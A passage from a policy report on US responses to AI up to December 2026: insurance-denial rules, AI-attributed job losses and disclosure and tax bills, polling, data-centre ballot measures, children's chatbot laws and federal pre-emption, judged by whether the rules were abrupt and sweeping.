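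California's SB 1120, signed in September 2024, requires a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. Software cannot refuse, delay or change care on those grounds, and any tool an insurer uses must take account of the individual patient's history and condition. The law was a smaller change than it sounds, because California already required a qualified physician to make such refusals. Cigna's patients had sued under that older rule a year earlier.

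Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025 that also limit what software can decide. More followed in 2026. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes a pattern of states letting insurers use AI for routine work but leaving the final decision to a person. Georgia's SB 444, for example, takes effect in January 2027. It lets insurers use AI in decisions but requires a human review, involving a clinician in the relevant field, before they can refuse care. Insurers do not have to tell patients or doctors that they use AI.

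Requiring a human to make the decision may achieve little by itself. A doctor signed every PxDx refusal, and UnitedHealth says that only doctors refuse care at naviHealth. A rule has more effect if it specifies what the reviewer must do, such as open the patient's file. Georgia's law partly does this, as does California's requirement that decisions consider individual circumstances. Regulators would still have to check how long reviewers spend on each case, which they can rarely see without an investigation or a leak.

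State laws also miss much of the problem. Federal law largely displaces them for Medicare Advantage, where most of the evidence about nH Predict comes from. They do not apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, a gap that Congress failed to close in 2001. Federal proposals to override state AI laws could weaken these laws further.

The federal government has extended automated review to traditional Medicare, which has seldom required prior authorization. In January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI and other tools to review requests for services that the government considers prone to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. Only a clinician may refuse a request, but the companies earn a share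 of the money Medicare saves, the same incentive that critics of Medicare Advantage object to.

The case for the trial is reasonable. An earlier scheme for non-emergency ambulance journeys saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, according to KFF. Traditional Medicare refused 22.9 per cent of the few requests it reviewed in 2024, a much higher share than private insurers refused. In 2022, the latest year with comparable data, it reversed only 29 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. A high refusal rate can therefore mean that reviewers are looking at the right services. But the trial is hard to reconcile with the idea that public anger forces governments to restrain an unpopular practice, because the government adopted the practice itself six months after asking insurers to use less of it.

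### Were the rules abrupt and sweeping?

Whether this case meets the five-year test depends partly on which grievance counts. Complaints about insurers refusing care easily meet it, since they go back to the managed care revolt of the 1990s, but complaints about software became common only in 2023, which is too recent.

| | Medicare Advantage rule, 2023 | California's SB 1120, 2024 | State laws of 2025 |
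|---|---|---|---|
| Years of documented grievance | About 25 for refusals | About 25 for refusals; under 2 for software | About 25 for refusals; about 2 for software |
| Earlier failed bills or rules | A prior authorization bill that passed the House in 2022 and died in the Senate | No well-known one; an older state law already required a doctor's decision | Differ by state |
| Trigger | An inspectors' report of April 2022, if a report counts | News reports of March 2023, or the UnitedHealth lawsuit of November 2023 | The killing of December 2024, if it had any effect |
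| Time from trigger to enactment | Just under a year | About 18 months, or about 10 | About 5 to 7 months |
| Who had the text ready | The Medicare agency | A state senator and the California Medical Association | Legislators who could draw on California's law |

The Medicare Advantage rule comes closest to meeting both definitions. It put enforceable duties on every insurer in a programme that covers more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries. But its most likely trigger was a technical report that few members of the public had heard of. The agency also proposed the rule in December 2022, three months before the news reports about PxDx and nH Predict. The state laws are not sweeping, because they restrict one practice and still let insurers refuse the same care as long as a person signs the denial letter.

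## Job losses attributed to AI

People who lose a job because of AI may never learn the reason, and those who are never hired because of it almost certainly won't, whereas patients at least get a letter when an insurer refuses their claim. Labour data from 2025 and 2026 show that young people are finding it harder to get into certain office jobs, and AI is one plausible cause. The data do not show a general loss of work.

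### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of payroll records from the American company ADP. The researchers followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by *exposure*, which is roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a model such as GPT-4 could help someone finish in half the time.

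Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 10 per cent in the other three groups. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, up from a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

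Total employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent over the same period, and even the most exposed occupations grew by 4 per cent. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did elsewhere, so the gap comes from weaker hiring.

Some details suggest that AI is a cause. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's model Claude to do a task for them rather than to help them do it, and it remains when technology firms are left out. But the size of the gap between more and less exposed occupations depends heavily on what else the researchers adjust for. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25.

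| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The last two figures are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, so a slump in graduate hiring for any reason would look much like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may affect graduates more because models are best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

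Public data give a stronger reason for caution about attributing job losses to AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) used government records to the end of 2025 to compare young workers with older ones, in exposed industries and in others. Young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 per cent relative to the level predicted from the other three groups. The same comparison for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, long before chatbots, showed falls of about 15 and 18 per cent. In those earlier episodes, however, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, whereas recently their employment has held up.

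Meng and Chen also used a national household survey, where the fall was about 12 per cent by one method and 2 per cent by another. They conclude that young people's access to exposed jobs has probably weakened, but that the data are not enough to attribute this to AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, however, cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment. But effects appeared sooner in some narrower markets. On one freelance platform, writing jobs had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent four months after ChatGPT's release. According to Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes much of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work. Adjusting for remote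 work narrows the ADP gap by less than three points, which suggests that it is not the main cause of that gap.

### Call centres

Customer service is among the jobs in which chatbots most obviously replace people. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight showed lower headcount than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled while other office work kept growing.

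That timing suggests a link to AI, and the comparison with other office work makes a general slowdown an unlikely explanation. But the fall is still modest after almost three years, and it hasn't reached everyone. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing firms in the Philippines, which employ about 1.9 million people, not all of them in call centres, are still adding staff. Economists who spoke to Fortune (2026) suggest that AI may even help such countries, because translation tools make it easier to hire abroad. Some jobs lost in rich countries may therefore have moved to poorer ones with AI's help.

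Revelio finds that only 10.8 per cent of call-centre workers who change occupation move into technical support, software or similar work that pays more. Half go into other service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

### Why employers' explanations are unreliable

The most quoted figures on AI job losses come from employers' announcements, which the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts every month. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 planned job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from under 5 per cent to 21 per cent.

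The share rose partly because other cuts fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in the Challenger firm's own *Challenger Report*, shows that total announcements fell by 41 per cent. More than half of that drop came from government, which had announced very large cuts in 2025. The AI count is also erratic. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives 20,992 AI-related cuts for November, more than sixteen times October's figure. Firms' use of AI cannot have changed that much in a month. A few large announcements can move the total, and some are plans for years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

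Companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate AI's role in layoffs. Investors may reward a firm that says AI has made it leaner and punish one that admits to weak sales or careless hiring, and critics call the resulting exaggeration "AI washing". But a company that blames AI also invites union campaigns, hostile press coverage and perhaps a special tax, so it may prefer to say "restructuring". Since 2025, New York has asked employers to disclose in their layoff notices to the state whether AI was a cause. According to Giella, no notice cited AI in the first year. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The lack of any such disclosure is hard to reconcile with the national count unless some employers give investors one reason and the state another.

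Even an honest employer may not know whether AI caused a job cut. Suppose a company has 100 people answering customers, software takes over a tenth of the work, and orders fall by a tenth in the same year. The company now needs 81 people, and the manager could truthfully blame the 19 lost jobs on AI, the market or both. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports sensible advice from Challenger and the data firm Lightcast that employers who cite AI should name the work it changes, which outsiders could then check.

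Layoff announcements also miss the effect with the best evidence, reduced hiring of young workers, because a company that stops recruiting 23-year-olds has no layoffs to announce.

### Fear for one's own job and for other people's

Americans are much more worried about jobs in general than about their own. According to polling that Platformer cites, nearly two thirds expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years and only 5 per cent expect it to increase them. When the Pew Research Center surveyed workers in late 2024, about a third expected AI to mean fewer opportunities for them personally. The gap is approximate because the questions were worded differently and Pew asked only workers.

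People who expect AI to take other people's jobs have less reason to join a campaign than people who expect to lose their own, but their worry can still affect how they vote. Research on elections has long found that voters' views of the national economy predict their choices better than their own finances do. The larger obstacle to political action is probably that few of these people have yet seen the harm happen to someone they know, as many critics of managed care had.

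### The Luddites and the China shock

Governments have sometimes banned a machine to protect jobs, mostly when the threatened workers had political power. In the late seventeenth century the Holy Roman Empire outlawed the ribbon loom, on which one person could weave many ribbons at once. The ban followed decades of complaints from guilds, whose members helped govern many towns. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters used bargaining power instead. They struck for almost five months and won a contract, rather than a law, that limits how studios use AI.

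Between 1811 and 1816, the English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines at night, for reasons that differed by region. In Yorkshire, cloth finishers attacked new shearing frames that did their work. In Nottinghamshire, the stocking frames were an old design, and knitters objected to employers who used them to make shoddy goods with untrained labour. Parliament had already loosened regulation in 1809, when it repealed old laws that restricted machinery in the wool trade. In 1812 it made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged or transported dozens of people.

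The knitters' leader, Gravener Henson, took a bill to regulate their trade to London in 1812. The Commons passed it, but the Lords rejected it. So an old grievance, a dramatic series of events and a finished bill were not enough for people who mostly could not vote. The violence also let ministers, who feared a revolution like the French one, blame the workers instead of their employers. When Parliament began to regulate textile factories seriously, in 1833, it limited children's working hours but did not restrict the machines.

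American factory workers could vote, but they still waited a long time for protection from Chinese imports. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the United States lost about a third of its manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2010. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson attributed about a quarter of the decline up to 2007 to Chinese imports, with the damage concentrated in particular towns. The House passed a bill against China's currency policy in 2010 and the Senate passed another in 2011, but neither passed both chambers. Broad tariffs on Chinese goods came only in 2018, when President Donald Trump imposed them under a 1974 law.

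The closest thing to a trigger for the tariffs was the 2016 election, not a scandal. The election came about twenty months earlier, so the tariffs were not abrupt by this report's definition. The government officially justified them as a response to China's treatment of American technology, not to job losses. Still, they suggest that concentrated job losses can lead to drastic policy through a change of president, after a delay of well over a decade.

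Automation also eliminated factory jobs in those years, and no American government restricted industrial robots. Politicians could blame a foreign country and the predecessors who had signed trade deals with it, while the retailers and shoppers who benefited from cheap imports largely escaped blame. Politicians could redirect anger over AI in the same way. If an American firm replaces its staff with American software and sends the remaining work to Manila, some politicians will find it easier to attack the outsourcing than the software.

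### Disclosure, taxes and driverless trucks

Most of the proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have employers provide information or AI companies pay money. The table shows their status in early December 2026 unless it lists an earlier date.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notices | Ask employers whether AI contributed | In use since 2025 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Require similar disclosure, and tell job applicants when employers use AI | In force since October 2026 |
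| California's SB 951 | Add information on AI to layoff notices | Law; takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Make private employers report how AI affects their workforce | Awaiting the governor's signature in late August 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make companies and federal agencies report AI layoffs | Pending in Congress |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Tax AI companies to fund public jobs | Pending in Congress |
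| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Take half of the equity of certain AI companies for the public | Not enacted |
| Human drivers in heavy driverless trucks, California | Ban driverless operation of heavy trucks | Vetoed in 2023 and 2024 |

California's bill was narrowed considerably before it became law. The March 2026 version would have required employers to give 90 days' warning before technology displaced workers and barred them from discharging those workers in that time, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026). It would also have required employers to notify the government of a "technology hiring disruption", which might have captured the missing entry-level jobs. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September adds a disclosure to notices that employers already had to send. The 60-day notice period, the penalties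 and the size of layoff covered stay the same, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's Chamber of Commerce still opposed the law, citing costs and potential penalties.

SB 951 is neither abrupt nor sweeping by this report's definitions. It had no obvious trigger, complaints about generative AI and jobs were less than four years old, and it leaves employers as free as before to replace people. Its supporters argue that better information has to come first. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) says policymakers lack reliable data on when and how AI contributes to layoffs. That is true, but a notice that relies on the employer's own explanation will only partly fix the problem.

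In Congress, disclosure has support from both parties. The Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced the Senate bill in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. The tax bills come from the left, including the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee introduced on 6 August. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that large AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of the tokens (small pieces of text) their models process or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. These rates would increase as unemployment rises above 5 per cent.

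That last feature would avoid the delay in the friction model, because the tax would go up without another vote. The tax would respond to all unemployment, though, whether or not AI had caused it. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) gives October's unemployment rate as 4.1 per cent, at which companies would pay the minimum.

Senator Bernie Sanders has a more drastic plan, under which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in shares. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would have the industry pay for a fund for training and a stronger safety net. Its supporters include the president of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. Senator Ron Wyden would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if joblessness jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers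 weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of models. None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

Only the truck bills would have blocked the use of a technology. California's legislature passed them by large majorities with the Teamsters' backing, on grounds of safety as well as jobs, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. He later signed the disclosure law, which did not stop companies from using any technology.

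### Job loss and denied claims compared

| | Denied insurance claims | Jobs lost to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear villain | The insurer, whose name is on the letter | The employer, the AI company or nobody |
| Identifiable victim | A patient with a diagnosis and a bill | A laid-off worker, but seldom a person whom nobody hired |
| Remedy ready to enact | Rules on who may refuse care, and how | Disclosure and tax bills; no agreed way to save the job |
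| Single event as trigger | News reports and a lawsuit in 2023 | None so far |

Denied insurance claims look more likely than job losses to produce quick rules, mainly because the remedy is simpler. A legislator can propose in one sentence that an insurer pay for a treatment it wrongly refused. Hardly anyone proposes to make a company rehire people whose work a machine now does more cheaply, and the company's customers may like the lower prices. Workers and politicians also disagree about whether to slow AI down, share its profits or retrain people for other jobs.

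Job loss has one advantage as a political cause because unions are organised, with staff, money and members in every state, while patients seldom know one another and most of them recover or give up. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 951 and a second new law, SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. SB 947 closely resembles the insurance laws because it addresses an obvious wrong, software firing people, with an easy remedy, requiring a human to check the decision. Rules on how employers use software to manage workers may pass more easily than rules on whether employers can replace workers with it.

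A trigger could still come. In Di Tella and Dubra's model, people get angry when they learn that a company is selfish, so the most damaging event might be a small one, such as the discovery of emails in which executives of a profitable firm admit they cited AI to hide ordinary cost-cutting. A recession would put far more people out of work within a few months, but it would also give employers another explanation for every layoff. Meng and Chen's results suggest that young workers in exposed jobs would do badly in a recession even if AI played no part.

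## Polls, ballots and new laws on AI up to December 2026

About half of Americans say the spread of AI worries them more than it excites them, though most have neither lost a job to AI nor had software reject their insurance claim. A view like that can last for years without changing an election or a law, so it makes sense to measure separately what people think of AI, how much they care, and what they and their legislators have done about it.

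### Opinion since 2021

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people since 2021 how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the percentage in each age group who feel more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
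| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Overall concern has hardly changed since 2023, but it has grown by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

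When Pew first asked the question, in 2021, it described AI as computer programs that learn to do human tasks, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The result moved by only one point when Pew dropped that description the next year, so the wording probably didn't matter much.

Three flat years count against the idea of steadily rising anger, but not against the backlog model, which requires only that governments leave complaints unanswered. Some specific fears have grown, though. In June 2026, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

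Opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, is much more lopsided. In a telephone survey conducted in March 2026 and published in May, Gallup asked about 1,000 adults whether they would favour or oppose building "a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology" (question list in Gallup, 2026). Seventy-one per cent were opposed, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 per cent since Gallup first asked in 2001. The comparison is a little unfair to data centres, because the nuclear question reminded people that the plant would supply electricity, which everyone uses.

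### Why people use what they dislike

Americans have taken up chatbots quickly. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in February that about half of adults use one and about a quarter do so every day. The share using ChatGPT rose from 34 to 44 per cent in a year. In the same survey, 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and about two thirds thought it was advancing too quickly. The heavy users and the critics partly overlap, since adults under 30 stand out both for using AI and for expecting it to do harm.

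MIT Technology Review suggests that people are frustrated less with the technology than with companies' relentless efforts to push it into every part of life, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Kate Devlin, whose institute at King's College London has studied resistance to AI in Britain, similarly writes in *Down with AI doom* (2026) that people are increasingly frustrated at having no say in how the technology develops. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more afraid of what AI will bring.

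This reading is plausible, and people's own experience of chatbots supports it. Three in ten Americans told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and only 5 per cent said they hurt it. But the evidence is indirect. Pew's main question is about the "increased use" of AI in daily life, so someone who dislikes the technology and someone who only dislikes having it forced on them would give the same answer. The differences between countries could also come from wealth, since people in rich countries may have more to lose from change. To settle the matter, a poll would have to ask separately about imposed uses, such as AI summaries that appear unasked above search results, and chosen ones, such as chatbots that people open themselves.

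Users who complain about a product but keep using it tend to protect it from regulation, as Uber's riders did in New York. A law that took chatbots away from adults would probably provoke the same reaction, but a ban on local data centres would not, because residents could still use ChatGPT.

### How much AI matters to voters

Very few voters put AI first. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1 per cent chose AI. In June, Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that 1 per cent of voters considered AI the biggest issue facing the country and another 3 per cent ranked it second. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) asked people an open-ended question about which issues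 they wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. Two per cent mentioned technology or AI, while 27 per cent mentioned the economy.

Only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

Polls that make people choose one issue understate AI's political importance. Someone angry that a data centre has raised their electricity bill may answer "cost of living", the most common reply in Pew's survey. Also, until recently, very few people considered AI an important issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes a poll in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the past year than any other.

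In November's exit polls, by contrast, more than half of midterm voters said data centres were a major factor, although they were not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Both results can be right, because voters can name several major factors, and asking about a subject reminds people that they care about it. The exit polls also show the limits of that concern, since most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

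In 1998, during the revolt against managed care, about a third of Americans called the issue important to their vote, yet Congress failed to pass a patients' bill of rights. AI has one political advantage over managed care in its later years, because it has not yet become a partisan issue. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked people which party they agreed with on twelve subjects. On AI, 51 per cent said neither, far more than on any other subject, and the rest split almost evenly.

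Agreement between the parties may not last. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 per cent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 per cent. The most likely reason is the change of president, which has little to do with AI. But if people judge AI rules by who is in the White House, a scandal could divide them, as the FTX collapse did.

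### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count, which Political Wire reported that month. The news outlet Capital B reported in November that the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

Measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents have organised, so these votes do not show what a national referendum would produce. Still, the results are consistent with Gallup's poll. Local votes were only part of the resistance. According to a Data Center Watch analysis cited by Platformer, opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The number of organised opposition groups had doubled to 833, in 49 states. The project count combines delays with cancellations, so companies may eventually build some of those data centres.

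New York State adopted a one-year moratorium on data centre construction in July 2026. A moratorium is easier to adopt quickly than most laws because it doesn't require a finished set of rules. It also postpones the harder decisions, such as who should pay for new power lines, to the following year.

Local politics explains much of the speed. A data centre harms a particular place, which is one of Birkland's conditions for an event that focuses attention, and a proposal faces far fewer vetoes in a town council or local ballot than in Congress. The issue has also reached national politics. In August, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned AI companies that data centres were hurting the party's chances in Ohio, according to *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Axios.

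### Are data centres a stand-in for AI?

When Gallup asked opponents of data centres in April to explain their position in their own words, most gave reasons related to the buildings themselves. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. Sixteen per cent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth worried about traffic, land use and other effects on local life, and a similar share about higher bills and other costs. Worries about AI itself accounted for most of the remaining answers. People with those worries might oppose data centres because a building is the only part of the AI industry that a town can vote on.

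Platformer, by contrast, calls the fear of losing one's job a primary anxiety behind the opposition. Few people gave Gallup this reason, but Platformer could still be right, because "it will use too much water" sounds like a better argument at a planning meeting than "I am afraid of AI". Platformer also says that complaints about water use have often been overstated, but that higher electricity bills, tax breaks and constant low-frequency vibration are real problems.

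Gallup's figures give little sign that people oppose data centres mainly because they are hostile to AI. Young adults are clearly the most pessimistic about AI, but 74 per cent of people under 35 opposed a local data centre, compared with 69 per cent of those over 54, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of this size. Concern for the environment made a larger difference, with opposition at 78 per cent among people worried about the quality of the environment and 52 per cent among those who were not. Since most of the people who were not worried still opposed a local data centre, environmental concern does not explain all of the opposition.

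Companies have offered to cover increases in electricity rates, and in some towns they have promised jobs, clean-water investment or, in one Louisiana parish, money that paid for $50,000 teacher bonuses. These offers are a rough test of whether people object only to the local burdens. If so, they should win many people over. The November results suggest that the offers had not done so by then, though the towns that voted may not have been the ones with the best offers. The local burdens seem to be the main reason for the opposition, and dislike of AI seems to make people less willing to put up with them. A warehouse that used as much power would probably also meet resistance, but somewhat less.

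Data centres have started to raise costs for people who live nowhere near one. Demand for memory chips has made other electronics, such as games consoles, more expensive, and Platformer reports that Apple raised the prices of some laptops and tablets by as much as 25 per cent. Local ballots cannot address complaints about AI that stem from these higher prices.

### Chatbot rules for children

Rules on chatbots for children followed deaths, whereas local rules on data centres came without any single dramatic event. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT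 had discouraged their son from confiding in them. OpenAI denies responsibility. Unlike most harms from AI, each of these cases had a named victim, a company to blame and a remedy that legislators could easily describe.

California was the first to act on a large scale. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, in January 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit and before the Raines'. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October, seven weeks after the Raines sued. It requires operators to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to keep sexual material away from minors. The final text dropped an earlier version's requirement for independent audits, so the second lawsuit did not toughen this bill the way the Elixir deaths toughened the 1938 drug bill. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which he feared could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

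The audits came back a year later, in September 2026, when Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they have tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York State Bans 'Unsafe' Chatbots for Kids*).

New York followed a similar path, adopting a milder law in 2025 that dealt mainly with suicidal users. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul, who was campaigning for re-election, signed a much more detailed one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans companion chatbots from using a dozen features with anyone under 18. For example, a chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with feelings or has a real relationship with the child, and it may not flatter the child or encourage secrecy. The state attorney general can sue companies that break the rules, and the penalties include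 shutting the chatbot down. Also in October, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

The age of the grievance again depends on how broadly one defines it. Complaints about companion chatbots were public by February 2023, when Italy's privacy regulator acted against the app Replika, partly over risks to minors. Complaints about children's safety online are far older, and Congress passed a law on children's online privacy in 1998.

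| Rule | Years of documented grievance | Trigger | Time from trigger to enactment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, October 2025 | Under 3 for chatbots; 27 for children online | Garcia's lawsuit, or the Raines' | Just under 12 months, or 7 weeks | Sweeping; abrupt only if the older grievance counts |
| California's audit law, September 2026 | Under 4; 28 | The Raines' lawsuit | About 13 months | Sweeping, not abrupt |
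| New York's chatbot law, October 2026 | Under 4; 28 | The Raines' lawsuit | 14 months | Sweeping, not abrupt |
| New York's moratorium, July 2026 | Recent as a national issue; Gallup first asked in 2026 | None obvious | Not applicable | Neither; it stops one activity for a year |
| Local data centre measures, November 2026 | The same | None obvious | Not applicable | Neither; each covers one place |

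The chatbot laws count as sweeping because they put enforceable duties on every company that offers such a product in the state, although they protect only some users. None of the rules clearly meets both definitions. California and New York behaved more like governments that tighten their rules every year, as the thermostatic model predicts, than like governments that ignore a problem for years. Companies had also begun to make concessions on their own. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

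### Washington against the states

State legislators introduced more than 2,100 bills on AI, according to a count Newsroom America cites from MIT Technology Review. Most bills never become law, so the count is a better measure of interest than of regulation. Levy (2026) found in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that by June legislators had introduced more bills than in the previous year, with Republicans among the sponsors. After governors vetoed or weakened broad laws as too hard on the industry, legislators mostly gave up on them and turned to narrower rules on chatbots, employers' use of AI, insurance denials and the most dangerous models.

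The federal government has tried several times to stop state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill later that year. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome" and threatening to withhold some federal grants from states that had them. The White House has since urged Congress to override state laws that conflict with its own approach, but a bipartisan House draft drew heavy criticism from both parties in June 2026.

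The order did not seem to discourage the states. In a June article, Levy found no sign that the White House had yet sued a state or withheld money under the order. It may have had more influence on what the states chose to regulate. The White House promised to spare laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, so legislators could pass chatbot rules for minors at little risk. Legislators would probably have started with those rules anyway, for the same reasons that helped age limits on social media pass.

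Successful pre-emption would matter a great deal in the friction model because it would move AI regulation from fifty state legislatures, some of which adjust their rules every year, to Congress, which seldom does. Complaints that the states now deal with piecemeal could then accumulate at the federal level, as complaints about self-insured health plans did under ERISA. It is uncertain whether that would eventually lead to a larger federal law, given how the patients' bill of rights ended.

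### Two state legislators go to Congress

Two Democrats who had written state AI laws won tight races for the House in November, according to Claims Journal's *Two Architects of Key State AI Laws Come to Washington* (2026). Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote a law on catastrophic risks from AI. Manny Rutinel of Colorado wrote a law, revised by the state in May 2026, against discrimination by AI in areas such as jobs and housing. Both received donations from AI safety advocates, including employees of the leading AI companies, and millions of dollars in support from political committees that back pro-regulation candidates.

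Their victories are weak evidence of how many votes AI changed. In Pew's July survey, 42 per cent of registered voters described their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump, and only 2 per cent of adults wanted candidates to talk about technology or AI. Wiener and Rutinel do closely fit the description of policy entrepreneurs. Each spent years on the subject when it was less popular, and Wiener negotiated the wording of his bills in person with other legislators.

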